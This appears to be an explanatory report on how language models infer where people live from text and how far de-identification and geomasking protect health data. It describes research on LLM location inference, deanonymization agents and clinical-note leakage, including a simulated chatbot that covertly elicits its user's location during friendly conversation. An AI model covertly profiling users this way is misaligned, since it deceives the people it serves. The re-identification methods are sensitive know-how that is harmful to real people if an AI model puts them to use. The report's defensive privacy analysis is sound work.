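# Language models that infer where people live from text, and how far geomasking protects against them

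## How a release of health data can reveal where someone lives

*Geoprivacy in Neighbourhoods and Health Research* (2022) defines geoprivacy as a person's right to prevent disclosure of where they live, work and travel. In health research, this right can conflict with other researchers' good reasons for requesting records that tie a diagnosis to a home. Before sharing such records, the hospital, agency or research team that has them (the data holder) removes or alters the identifying details, which is called de-identification. This lowers the risk of re-identification, which means linking a record back to the person it describes, but may not eliminate it. An intruder is anyone who tries to learn a person's identity, address or health details from the released data, whether a curious neighbour or a criminal.

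A de-identified record can still reveal where someone lives, either through its location, which researchers often keep in some blurred form, or through its text. A clinical note may mention a smell, a bus route or a flight of steps. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can read a passage and answer questions about it, can often estimate where the writer or patient lives from such clues, which is called location inference.

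### Why researchers want locations

Much of what makes people ill depends on where they live. *Ensuring Confidentiality of Geocoded Health Data* (Zandbergen, 2014) gives the usual examples: travel time to the nearest health facility, distance to a source of pollution, and the quality of the air, water and soil at home. Researchers can also use a patient's location as a substitute for facts that nobody collected, by attaching census figures for the surrounding area to each patient.

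Area totals work poorly for some of these purposes. Cluster detection, the search for places with more cases than chance would produce, loses much of its power without individual points, and some methods don't work at all. Small errors in location can matter too. *Cartographic privacy* (Swanlund, Schuurman and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on children's outdoor play in which a shift of 50 m could move a point from a park to a school.

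The people who can analyze health data often work outside the organization that holds it. Ajayakumar, Curtis and Curtis (2019), in *Addressing the data guardian and geospatial scientist collaborator dilemma*, describe a doctor who wants a map of every paramedic call-out for asthma but whose hospital has no mapping specialist. The hospital must either send the records to an outside specialist or have the specialist wait for ethics approval and perhaps travel to a secure room on site.

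*De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023) lists burglary, assault and other violence among the dangers of an exposed location, and discrimination and psychological harm among those of exposed personal information. People who lose trust may also stop giving data, or give false data. *Geospatial Epidemiology in Low-Resource Settings* warns that a map of HIV or tuberculosis hotspots can bring discrimination on everyone who lives in those areas, even if nobody can identify a single patient from it.

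### A fictional release

Suppose the only hospital in Port Ellery, an invented city, wants to publish the table below. The table gives home points in metres east and north on a city grid, and the hospital has moved each point by a few hundred metres. The area code stands for a borough.

| Record | Masked home point | Area | Age | Sex | Diagnosis | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,450 E, 1,555 N | 12 | 34 | F | Asthma | Wheeze worse when the brewery is working; smell gets into the back bedroom. |
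| 2 | 4,120 E, 2,310 N | 12 | 37 | F | Tuberculosis | Lives alone. Daughter phones on Sundays. |
| 3 | 3,890 E, 1,720 N | 12 | 71 | M | Chronic bronchitis | Breathless on the steps up from the ferry to his door. |
| 4 | 4,630 E, 2,040 N | 12 | 78 | M | Type 2 diabetes | Diet reviewed, no change to tablets. |
| 5 | 7,210 E, 3,365 N | 15 | 52 | F | HIV | Missed two visits after the number 9 bus stopped running. |
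| 6 | 6,875 E, 2,990 N | 15 | 58 | F | HIV | Feeling well. Bloods in six months. |

### From a point to a home, and from a sentence to a home

Geocoding turns a street address into a point on a map. Reverse geocoding turns a published point back into an address, and common directories then list who lives there. Geocoding can itself disclose an address before any data are released. Rundle, Bader and Mooney (2022) point out in *The Disclosure of Personally Identifiable Information in Studies of Neighborhood Contexts* that several popular tools send patients' addresses over the internet to an outside company.

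A dot on a published map can reveal where a patient lives, even if the map is only an image. In *An unsupervised classification method for inferring original case locations*, Brownstein, Cassa and colleagues (2006) selected 550 buildings in Boston, plotted them as if patients lived there, and tried to recover the buildings from the image. Software aligned the image with real coordinates and found the centre of each dot. From a map of journal print quality, the method identified 79% of the buildings exactly and came within 14 m of all of them. From a coarse web image, it identified 26% exactly and came within 70 m, about one city block, of 99.8%. The patients were invented, so these figures show how accurate the method was, not how many real breaches have occurred. The test was also somewhat easier than a real case because the researchers plotted the true centre of each building, while ordinary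 geocoding often places points slightly off.

Researchers have located real homes the same way. In *Spatial confidentiality and GIS*, Curtis, Mills and Leitner (2006) recovered points from a newspaper map of Hurricane Katrina deaths, and many of them led to an actual address or one in the immediate vicinity. Zandbergen cites a study of crime incidents in Vienna in which online tools and directories could identify 68% of the probable victims by name. Ajayakumar and colleagues cite a count of more than 68,000 home addresses made vulnerable by maps in 41 academic articles over eight years.

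Unlike Brownstein's dots, Port Ellery's do not mark true locations, so an intruder who reverse geocodes record 1 will probably get the wrong house. Whether the intruder can then find the right one depends on the mask and on what else the record contains.

The note can also reveal where someone lives, even without coordinates. Record 3 contains no street name, but anyone who knows Port Ellery knows which steps climb from the ferry, and only a few streets lie at the top. Making that connection once took local knowledge or a patient online search. A language model trained on enough text about the city may make the same connection, and it can process every note in a file. Garfinkel and colleagues already caution that methods from the 1980s and 1990s for de-identifying narratives may no longer protect people, given good internet search and social media. The clue also makes the masked point easier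 to trace, because it rules out most of the homes from which the hospital could have moved it.

### Four basic terms

A quasi-identifier is a detail that does not identify a person by itself but may do so when combined with other details. In the Port Ellery table, "Female" fits four rows, but "Female, 34, Area 12" fits only one.

Location is often the detail that, combined with others such as age, singles a person out. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an example of six COVID-19 patients in south London. Two are in their fifties and can be told apart by hospital area. A patient in their twenties stands out by age alone, and news reports might be enough to name that person because young patients were rare at the start of the pandemic. Brownstein and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's work with 1990 US census data,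 in which five-digit ZIP code, gender and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

k-anonymity is the property that every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k-1 others in the dataset. With exact ages, each Port Ellery row is unique on area, age and sex, so k is 1. With ten-year age bands the rows fall into three pairs, and k is 2.

That count doesn't include the home point or the note. Someone has to decide which columns are quasi-identifiers, and k gives no assurance about the rest. If the hospital counted the masked points, k would fall back to 1 because they all differ.

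Aggregation replaces exact locations with labels or counts for larger areas. Record 3's home becomes "Area 12". A stricter version drops the individual rows and publishes only "Area 12: four patients; Area 15: two patients".

Geomasking moves the mapped point of each record so that it no longer marks the true address. The patient in record 1 lives at 4,210 E, 1,875 N. The released point lies 400 m away, at 4,450 E, 1,555 N. Publishers of large public datasets routinely do this. *Where environment and malaria intersect*, a study of malaria in Tanzania, used survey data in which the location of each group of households had been shifted by up to 2 km in towns and up to 10 km in the countryside.

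### Whose record it is, and what it adds

Garfinkel and colleagues distinguish identity disclosure, in which someone works out whom a record belongs to, from attribute disclosure, in which the release reveals a sensitive fact about a person. Either can happen without the other.

In the version of the table with ten-year age bands and no home points or notes, a neighbour might have participation knowledge, meaning they know that a particular person, here a 52-year-old woman in Area 15, is in the dataset. Rows 5 and 6 both fit her and both give the diagnosis as HIV, so the neighbour learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. A son who recognises his father in record 3 from the ferry steps has identified the record, but he learns nothing if he already knew everything in it. Swanlund and colleagues argue that such recognition is not in itself a privacy violation, and that the violation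 occurs when someone can use the data to learn more. That seems right as a rule for data holders, though few people who recognise a row will already know everything in it.

In March 2026 *The Guardian* tried to find one consenting volunteer in exposed data from UK Biobank, a research database on 500,000 people. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, her month and year of birth and the details of one major operation were enough to pinpoint her hospital diagnoses. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that its approach to confidentiality had not failed, because she had supplied the details herself, and that he had no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified". *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*, by the British campaign group medConfidential, raises a strong objection, which is that many friends and colleagues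 know when someone was born and when they had surgery. A test on one volunteer does not, however, show how often people could be re-identified.

The reported match relied on an operation and used no location, but a home address can serve the same purpose. In a 2021 case that Garfinkel and colleagues recount, a Catholic publication bought de-identified location data on users of a gay dating app and matched it to the residence of a prominent church official, who then resigned. The journalists started with the address and used it to find the record. A geomask therefore has to prevent an intruder from tracing a record to a home, and also from finding the record of someone whose home the intruder already knows.

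A data release can harm someone even if it leaves an intruder uncertain. Garfinkel and colleagues count a release as a disclosure if it raises an intruder's estimate of the probability that someone is in the dataset from 50% to 90%. They treat general findings differently. If a study shows more asthma near a brewery, a neighbour may suspect that people in any nearby house have asthma, but would suspect this whether or not those people had taken part.

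### Levels of precision

"The model found the location" can mean that it identified the right country or the right home. The six levels below distinguish such claims by precision. The city and the numbers of homes are fictional.

| Level | In the Port Ellery release | Homes an intruder must still consider |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The country the hospital is in | 11 million |
| City | Port Ellery | 190,000 |
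| Borough | Area 12 | 16,000 |
| Neighbourhood | The streets above the ferry | 1,500 |
| Street | One street at the top of the steps | 60 |
| Address | One building | 1, or several flats |

The last column gives the size of the candidate set, the homes or people an intruder still considers possible after using all available information. The hospital deliberately discloses the first three levels, the country and city through its name and the borough through the area code. An intruder who uses a language model to infer the city from a note therefore learns nothing new, although the same inference from an anonymous forum post could matter a great deal. For this release, the remaining risk is that an intruder could infer the levels in the bottom three rows.

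The same distance in metres can correspond to different levels in different places. Garfinkel and colleagues suggest that moving a point by 100 m may shield someone in a city, while the countryside may require 5 km or more. An address also does not always identify one person. Brownstein and colleagues note that a block of flats leaves some doubt about who the patient is, and a single-family house leaves much less. In either case, the address combined with the patient's age and sex can be enough to identify them.

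### What to release, in what form, and against whom

The data holder has to decide which columns to release, how exact to make them, and which intruders to plan for. The choice of intruders shapes the other two decisions, and official advice on it differs. The ICO, whose guidance has been under review since the law changed in June 2025, tells organisations to consider the means that someone is reasonably likely to use and to ignore purely hypothetical ones. Garfinkel and colleagues advise US government agencies to assume "sustained, worldwide re-identification attempts" on public data, though they too would base the final requirement on a risk assessment. Language models narrow the gap between the two positions because they make it cheaper to search thousands of notes for local clues, and the UK test gives more weight to a method as it becomes cheaper and more feasible.

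Giving the file only to approved researchers reduces the number of likely intruders, but other people may still get hold of it. Some of UK Biobank's approved researchers unintentionally put participant data online along with their computer code. In April 2026, UK Biobank also found de-identified participant data listed for sale on a Chinese consumer website. It believes nobody bought the data from those listings.

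The form of the release depends on what the recipient needs. A researcher studying whether asthma is linked to the brewery may need only each home's distance from it, which the hospital can calculate itself. *Geoprivacy in Neighbourhoods and Health Research* recommends sharing such derived measures instead of coordinates or full postcodes. The hospital should still round the distance, because an exact figure places the home on a thin ring around the brewery. A researcher looking for clusters does need points, but masked ones may be enough. The notes column is the hardest to justify releasing, because neither analysis uses it and the hospital cannot know what the notes reveal until somebody has read every one with a map of the city in mind.

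## What language models can infer about a writer's location

Language models infer a writer's location largely from details that the writer would not think of as revealing. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a driver complains online about an intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment contains no place name, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, answered that the writer was from Melbourne. Melbourne is the city best known for hook turns, in which a driver turning right waits on the left side of the intersection until the lights change, to keep the tram tracks clear.

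Melbourne is a reasonable inference but not a very precise one, since the city has about five million people. The inference also rests on the writer's commute. Most of Melbourne's hook turns are in or near the city centre, and many people who work there live elsewhere. An intruder looking for the writer's address would learn little more than the city.

### Kinds of clue

Staab and colleagues give many other examples, which they modelled on real comments but invented to avoid exposing anyone. All the examples in the table are theirs.

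| Kind of clue | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | A commute near Stanley Park | Vancouver |
| Local term | "Hawker center", a food court with many stalls | Singapore or Malaysia |
| Dialect | Sentences that end in "la" or "leh" | Singapore or Malaysia |
| Institution | Local ruins, half of them now in the British Museum | Athens |
| Transport | Fares that depend on the zone and the time of day | One of many cities |
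| Weather | More than a foot of snow on the driveway | A cold or mountainous region |
| Event | Marijuana becoming legal at a particular time | A US state that legalized it then |

Place names are the strongest of these clues and the easiest to spot. But only a small fraction of Reddit posts mention a location explicitly, according to *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), which describes a large collection of Reddit discussions. For the rest, an intruder has to rely on the weaker clues.

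Dialect appears throughout a person's writing, so deleting a sentence doesn't remove it. It usually indicates a region rather than a street. People also keep their dialect when they move, so someone from Singapore may still write "leh" after ten years in London.

### How weak clues add up

One post in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) mentions traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", a crowded mall and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced milky tea. Many cities have roundabouts, malls and industrial areas, but the roundabout and the mall together suggest the Gulf, and the district's name, the drink and the price suggest Qatar. Staab and colleagues describe a similar case in which the corner of "22nd and Flanders" is not enough to identify the city, but a remark about when marijuana became legal helps to identify it as Portland.

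A few everyday details can quickly narrow the search for a writer's home. Suppose someone on a forum in Port Ellery, which has 190,000 homes, mentions hearing the ferry horn in bed, walking uphill from the bus and living opposite a school. Say the horn carries to one home in 10, one home in 5 is uphill from a bus stop, and one in 20 is opposite a school. If the three clues are independent, they leave about 190 homes. They probably aren't, and if every home within earshot of the ferry is also uphill from a stop, the walk rules out no further homes and 950 remain. A mistaken clue harms the search more because it can exclude the right home, as could happen if the writer heard the horn while staying with a friend.

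A long posting history contains many clues of this sort. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system that reads a user's posts ten at a time and keeps a running profile. They ran it on 250 Reddit users with an average of 857 posts or comments each, and the system produced about 86 personal details per user. In one case, it took a user's worry about fitting into a small sports car as a hint about their height. The researchers checked 1,000 of the details by hand and judged nearly all of them correct. Because the users were pseudonymous, the researchers could confirm only that the details fitted the posts, not that they were true.

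Inferences about a writer often depend mainly on a few posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cite the posts behind each inference about a set of synthetic users. The model got 58.2% of personal attributes right from the cited posts alone, compared with 4.9% from the same number of posts picked at random. The full system, with access to the whole history, got 86.7% right. Location is only one of the eight attributes these figures cover. If it follows the same pattern, most sentences in a file of notes are harmless, and the data holder's difficulty is finding the ones that reveal where the writer lives.

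### From trained classifiers to general-purpose models

Researchers were locating people from their posts long before GPT-4. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) describes two older approaches. One looks up place names in a gazetteer, a directory of places and their coordinates. The other trains a program called a classifier on texts with known locations, so any word can count as evidence.

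Doran, Gokhale and Dagnino (2014), in *Accurate Local Estimation of Geo-Coordinates for Social Media Posts*, took the second approach in New York. They collected 574,948 tweets with GPS coordinates from downtown and midtown Manhattan and divided the area into a grid of 64 cells. Using about 70% of the tweets, they counted how often words and pairs of words appeared in each cell. For each new tweet, the program then applied Bayes' rule:

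P(cell | tweet) = P(tweet | cell) × P(cell) / P(tweet)

Here P(tweet | cell) is the probability that someone in the cell would write those words, and P(cell) is the cell's share of all tweets. Dividing by P(tweet) makes the probabilities for the 64 cells add up to 1. The program also blended in the results for neighbouring cells, because people tweet about things nearby. It then guessed the centre of the cell with the highest score.

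The average error was 2.15 km, but the researchers had told the program which part of the city to search, an area of only 51.44 km². In a square of that size, always guessing the middle would miss evenly spread points by about 2.7 km on average. When the program blended in only the adjacent cells, its average error was 3.38 km, which is worse than guessing the middle. Even the best version came within 1 km only about a fifth of the time. The program also estimated where people were when they tweeted, which in midtown Manhattan is often not where they live.

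A classifier trained on one site may not work well on another. Harrigian expected classifiers trained on Twitter to do worse on Reddit, partly because the two sites had different users, and so developed one for Reddit in *Geocoding Without Geotags* (2018).

General-purpose language models need no such preparation, because their developers have already trained them on text about a vast range of places. An intruder only has to supply the writer's posts. Collecting a large set of posts with known locations for every area of interest, which used to be the main expense, is now unnecessary. People in places too small to interest a researcher can therefore no longer assume that nobody has built a tool for finding them.

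### GPT-4 on 520 Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues carried out the first detailed test of this ability. They took public Reddit comments from 2012 to early 2016 and kept those from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. Many of these forums were about a particular city, state or country. Their sample contained 5,814 comments by 520 users.

The researchers had no record of where these users lived, so two researchers read the profiles and wrote down, where they could, each person's location and seven other attributes, such as age and income. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to work out. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in the harder cases, whereas GPT-4 received only the comments and their dates.

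GPT-4's first guess at the location matched the researchers' answer in 86.2% of the cases they scored. Across all eight attributes, its first guess matched 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Smaller models did worse, with two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 scoring 51% and 66% overall. The researchers took about 112 hours to label the profiles, while GPT-4 took less than half an hour and cost about $20.

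GPT-4 matched 86.2% of the 232 location answers of which the researchers were at least "quite certain". That is about 200 of the 520 profiles, or 38%. The researchers scored only these answers, not GPT-4's guesses about the other 288 people. All the users came from forums chosen for their personal content, so a random sample of Reddit users would presumably yield even fewer locations.

The researchers gave 71 of the 232 cases their lowest difficulty rating, reserved for facts stated outright in the text, so these required no inference. But the result doesn't depend on them, because even if GPT-4 got all 71 right, it must have matched about 80% of the other 161. It still matched about 55% of the location labels after commercial software had removed the place names.

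The researchers counted guesses as correct at different levels of precision. They recorded the most exact location they could, usually a city but sometimes only a state or country. They rejected "Ohio" when their own answer was Cleveland, but accepted London when their answer was the United Kingdom, although they could not tell whether London was right. The single score therefore mixes cities with whole countries and does not measure how often GPT-4 could find a street.

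The labels are also guesses by careful readers, which the users never confirmed. When the researchers labelled about a quarter of the data twice, they agreed on 222 of the 246 attributes that both labellers were reasonably sure of. This shows that the labels were consistent, but both labellers and the model could still make the same mistake, such as taking a joke seriously. The 86.2% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with people who had more information than it did.

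GPT-4 might also have seen these old comments during training, so the researchers gave it the beginnings of 720 longer comments and asked it to continue them. They found no sign that it had memorized users' comments, apart from widely copied material such as web addresses and well-known jokes. They did not publish the profiles, so nobody else can repeat the main test exactly.

In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a chatbot that tries to work out where its user lives while making friendly conversation. Testing this on real people would have been unethical, so GPT-4 played both parts. One copy played a user with an invented profile and instructions not to reveal personal details, and the other played the chatbot. In 224 conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot got the location right 60.3% of the time.

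One of the simulated users was a software engineer in Zurich who mentioned alpine peaks, heavy snow, and fondue and Glühwein at the Christmas markets. Unlike with the Reddit users, the researchers knew each simulated user's location. But a language model playing a resident of Zurich may bring up fondue more often than a real one would, which would make the task too easy. Real users, though, have no instructions to be careful, which may make them easier to locate than the simulated ones. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

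### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Later results are difficult to compare with these, partly because researchers have few real-world datasets for studying such inferences, a shortage that *Beyond PII* (2025) notes. The shortage is understandable, since publishing real posts with their writers' home locations would cause the harm that the research is meant to prevent. The topic has also received little attention. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, puts indirect inference of personal attributes at 5.8% of published work in the field.

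Many researchers use a synthetic substitute called SynthPAI, which *AccretionLink* (2026) describes as 7,823 English comments from 300 invented people. Khan and colleagues used part of this dataset to compare three profiling methods, all running on GPT-4o. One of the methods scored 93.8% on location.

This result is not directly comparable with GPT-4's, which was nearly eight points lower, because Khan and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it gave the correct larger area, while Staab and colleagues put such guesses in a separate category. The text is also artificial, and comments generated to fit a profile may contain clearer clues than comments people write for other reasons.

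OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.2 Thinking did less well on a different task. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) separates the facts a model can report about its users from its inferences about them. Two thirds of GPT-5.2's inferences about current residence received high scores, compared with 90% for the languages a person used and 80% for their interests. Conversations with an assistant may contain fewer clues to where someone lives than comments in a forum about Houston, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is worse than GPT-4 at locating people.

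Stronger models have since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Larger models did better than smaller ones in Staab and colleagues' test, so a current model could probably infer more from the same text than the published figures show. But no model can do better than chance on a note with no clue to location.

### Knowing a place and living there

All of these tests are about inferring where a person lives. In *Document Geocoding for Inferring Spatial Familiarity Within Reddit Text*, Smith, Gould and Manley (2026) argue for inferring which places a person knows well instead. People write about where they work, where they grew up and where they spend their weekends, and a language model cannot tell for certain which of these places is home.

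Smith and colleagues used a language model to infer which places each Reddit user was familiar with, and how familiar. They compared the results with users' "flair", a tag that users can choose to show beside their names in a forum. The tags were US states in one dataset and London boroughs in the other. The method did moderately well on the boroughs and better on the states. For the London users, the places the model inferred were an average of 3.48 km from the boundary of the borough in the user's flair.

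This distance of 3.48 km runs from places a person seems to know to the edge of a borough, so it does not show how close the method came to anyone's home. London boroughs average nearly 50 km², or about 7 km across, so 3.48 km is about half the width of a typical borough. In Port Ellery terms, the result is at borough level.

Smith and colleagues also tried the method on GeoText, an older set of tweets labelled with home locations. The inferred places matched the US flair better than the GeoText labels, and they conclude that flair is closer to what people's writing reflects, which is familiarity with a place. That is plausible, but the two datasets also come from different sites and contain different kinds of writing. Tweets are short, so they may just contain less evidence.

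*Firsthand Opiates Abuse on Social Media* (2019) assigned Reddit users to US states using their flair, statements such as "I live in" and their use of local forums. About 12% of the users had more than one location. *Mapping Cognitive Place Associations within the United Kingdom* gives a reason to look beyond travel data, which is that people associate places with each other regardless of physical movement. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) notes that the location in a user's profile often differs from the place the user is writing about.

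An intruder who mistakes a writer's workplace for their home will search the wrong streets and may settle on the wrong person, who can suffer as much as the right one would have. The possibility of this error is little reassurance for data holders. Many people know their own neighbourhood best, so the inferred place will often be their home. Someone trying to recognise a colleague in a dataset can also use a workplace just as well as a home address.

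### City, street and address

Most of these scores are for cities, states or countries, which a hospital's release usually discloses anyway. There is much less evidence about whether a model can find the right neighbourhood or street from ordinary writing.

The most precise results come from museum records. Fernando and colleagues tested language models on descriptions of where people had collected plants, animals and fungi. One describes a spot in New Zealand 1 km north of Makarora, near Pipson Creek. After extra training on such descriptions, a model placed an average of 65% of them within 10 km. In New York State, where it did best, it placed 67% within 1 km. These figures show what a model can do with text written to describe a location, which patients and forum users generally don't write.

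Models are less reliable when they have to recall coordinates from memory. Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, gave three openly available models the name and country of a place and asked for its coordinates. The average error was more than 200 km. When the researchers instead described where the place was relative to other places and supplied the coordinates of those places, the average error fell to between 36 and 92 km, depending on the model. This weakness gives writers little lasting protection, because an intruder can look up coordinates on an online map.

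Accuracy probably also varies by region and language. SynthPAI is entirely in English, and *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* describes Reddit's geography as heavily skewed towards a few large states and English-speaking countries. Scores from such data may not apply to a clinic in rural Tanzania or to notes in Swahili. People there aren't necessarily safer, because although a model may know less about the area, a detail that fits thousands of homes in a large city may fit only one in a village.

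Photographs can support much more precise guesses. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 photographs they had taken in California. With three guesses per photograph, GPT-5 placed 22% of them within about 560 m. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) used street scenes from South Korea. From the image alone, the best model placed 15.9% of the scenes within 1 km, compared with 56.5% when a caption revealed the area. Wrong guesses tended towards the largest cities, especially Seoul.

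### From a profile to a named person

An intruder often wants a person's name, and location is only one of several details that can help find it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a language model could find the name itself. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. A language model summarized each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search, then tried to identify each person.

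The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67% recall), and nine in ten of the names it gave were right (90% precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that the agent used the same signals as a skilled investigator would, and that the main change is in cost.

For larger numbers of accounts, they built a system that extracts details from each profile, searches a database for similar profiles, compares the closest candidates and discards doubtful matches. At 99% precision, its recall in linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn pages was 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for an older method. Recall at the same precision fell to 2.8% when the system linked Reddit users across different film communities. People on Hacker News often write about their work, which LinkedIn pages also describe, while opinions about films provide much less to match.

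The Hacker News users were also easier targets than most because they had published their own identities and so had little reason to hide details in their posts. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better to real attacks.

Even if it does, precision could be much lower. Suppose a web search could find only 100 of 1,000 people, and the agent correctly identifies 67 of them but gives a wrong name for 7% of all 1,000, about the same rate as in the experiment. It would then give 67 right names and 70 wrong ones, so an intruder who couldn't check them would be wrong about half the time.

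The closest parallel to a release of health data is a set of interviews with 125 scientists about the use of AI in research, which the AI company Anthropic published in partly redacted form. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists who had talked about their past research, and judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. They could not fully verify the nine, so they relied on how well each transcript fitted the scientist's public record. Scientists are unusually easy to identify this way because they publish detailed accounts of their work. Few patients leave such a record, but some write about their illness online under their own names, and an intruder could compare those posts with a clinical note in the same way.

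## What de-identified clinical notes still reveal about a patient's neighbourhood

A clinical note usually gives an intruder fewer clues about where someone lives than years of forum posts do, because it often covers a single visit and hospitals remove the obvious identifiers before sharing it. Many US hospitals follow the Safe Harbor rule of HIPAA, the country's health privacy law. The rule requires them to remove 18 categories of identifier, including names, exact dates and any place smaller than a state, apart from the first three digits of most ZIP codes.

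In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether de-identified notes still indicate which part of New York City a patient lives in. They collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large academic hospital system, and removed the identifiers with a free program called Philter. They then trained a small language model to predict facts about the patients from the remaining text.

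### What a scrubbing program removes

*Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, by Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020), describes a program from the University of California, San Francisco that splits a note into words and runs them through a series of checks. Patterns find items with a predictable form, such as phone numbers and postcodes. A grammar check separates the "white" in "white fluid" from the surname White, and lists of American first names and surnames catch most names. A list of about 195,000 medical terms and common English words determines which remaining words can stay. Philter blanks out anything it has not marked as safe.

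In a test on 2,000 notes from the hospital where it was developed, the de-identification tool Philter removed 99.46% of the identifying words, leaving about one in 185. About a fifth of the words it removed were not identifying.

Such results may not carry over to another hospital, where staff use different templates and abbreviations. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) mentions a program that was trained on one set of notes and found only 39% of the names in another, where dictionary-based tools found 97%. Philter relies mainly on rules and word lists, so it is less likely to miss that many names, but its lists cannot include every local name.

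Even if Philter worked perfectly, it would probably leave the first note in the Port Ellery table almost intact, because no pattern or list of names would pick out the ordinary words "brewery", "smell" and "bedroom".

### Why an illness can point to a place

Jiang and colleagues argue that a clinical note can reveal something about where a patient lives even when scrubbing misses no identifiers. People's homes and jobs affect their ZIP codes, illnesses and habits, and a clinician's note may draw on all three. Scrubbing removes the ZIP code but leaves the illnesses and habits, which vary from place to place and so still carry some information about the patient's home. In the researchers' invented example, a scrubbed note describes a pregnant patient who loves dressage. A reader can infer that she is an adult woman and probably lives in an affluent area.

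The paper's title refers to the conflict this creates. To break the link completely, a hospital would also have to remove the illnesses and habits, but people want the notes for their information about illnesses.

The argument shows that a link exists but not how strong it is, and the link can be weak for a common illness. Suppose 8% of people in Port Ellery's Area 12 have asthma, compared with 4% in the rest of the city. Area 12 has 16,000 of the city's 190,000 homes, so before reading anything an intruder would put the chance that a patient lives there at about 8%. Learning that the patient has asthma raises it to about 16%, so an intruder who guessed Area 12 would still be wrong about five times out of six.

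The researchers' maps of New York suggest similar differences. Average hospital stays ranged from 3.7 to 8.7 days across ZIP codes, but the middle 60% of these averages were between about 5.5 and 6.8 days. Some of the extreme values may come from the random noise the researchers added to protect privacy and from small numbers of patients, since the maps include any ZIP code with at least ten records.

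### Predicting the borough

The language model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. It has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and is tiny by current standards. The researchers chose a version trained only on general text and trained a separate copy to predict each of six attributes:

- sex
- the year of the note
- the month of the note
- home area, meaning one of New York's five boroughs or "others"
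- whether the patient's ZIP code was above or below the median income
- public or private insurance

The study used 80% of the patients for training, 10% for choosing the best version of the model and 10% for the final test. All of a patient's notes went into the same group, so the model could not do well by recognising patients from the training data.

The results below for the home area are AUCs, given as weighted averages over the six areas. The AUC for Brooklyn, for example, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient from Brooklyn a higher Brooklyn score than a randomly chosen patient from elsewhere. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect model 100%.

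| What the model had to go on | AUC for home area |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50 |
| Diagnosis alone | 58.57 |
| Scrubbed note | 78.35 |
| Identified note | 82.78 |

An AUC of 78.35 means that the model usually ranked patients in the right order, not that it named the right borough 78% of the time. The signal is clear but coarse, since Brooklyn alone has more than 2.5 million people. Port Ellery's hospital publishes the borough anyway, but a US hospital that follows Safe Harbor has to remove it, so predicting the borough from that hospital's notes partly restores information the rule was meant to hide.

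Scrubbing lowered the AUC by only 4.43 points, probably because the identifiers gave the model little information about the borough in the first place. Jiang and colleagues instead conclude that the vast majority of the re-identification risk comes from material that the rules treat as safe to share. But if the identified notes had regularly included home addresses, a model should have scored close to 100 on them, and the actual score was low. Most of the notes probably had no address, or had it outside the few hundred words that BERT can read at once. Scrubbing would presumably lower the AUC much more if every note had an address at the top.

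The researchers attribute the difference between 58.57 and 78.35 mainly to non-medical details such as hobbies. But a scrubbed note also contains symptoms, treatments, test results and any identifiers that Philter missed, none of which appear in a bare diagnosis. It may also reveal where the patient was treated. NYU Langone's system has three sites with very different patients, and people often go to a hospital near home. A template or abbreviation used at only one site could therefore indicate a patient's borough without revealing anything about their life. The diagnosis could also indicate the site if the sites treat different conditions. Repeating the test within a single site would show how much of the signal remains without these differences.

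### Identifiers that only the hospital would recognise

Scrubbing programs miss names of this kind. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (protected health information, HIPAA's term for identifiable health data), Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) studied 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital in Houston, in which trained annotators had labelled 5,322 identifiers. Two programs built for de-identification removed 75.9% and 80.1% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, removed 96.0% when its instructions covered only the standard HIPAA categories.

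Sonnet missed 211 identifiers, 61 of them specific to the hospital: 38 abbreviations of institutions' names (such as "TCH"), 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 department or clinic codes. An outsider has no particular reason to read "TCH" as a hospital's name in a text full of medical abbreviations. When the researchers told the model which kinds of local identifier to look for, it caught 48 of the 61 but also removed more harmless text.

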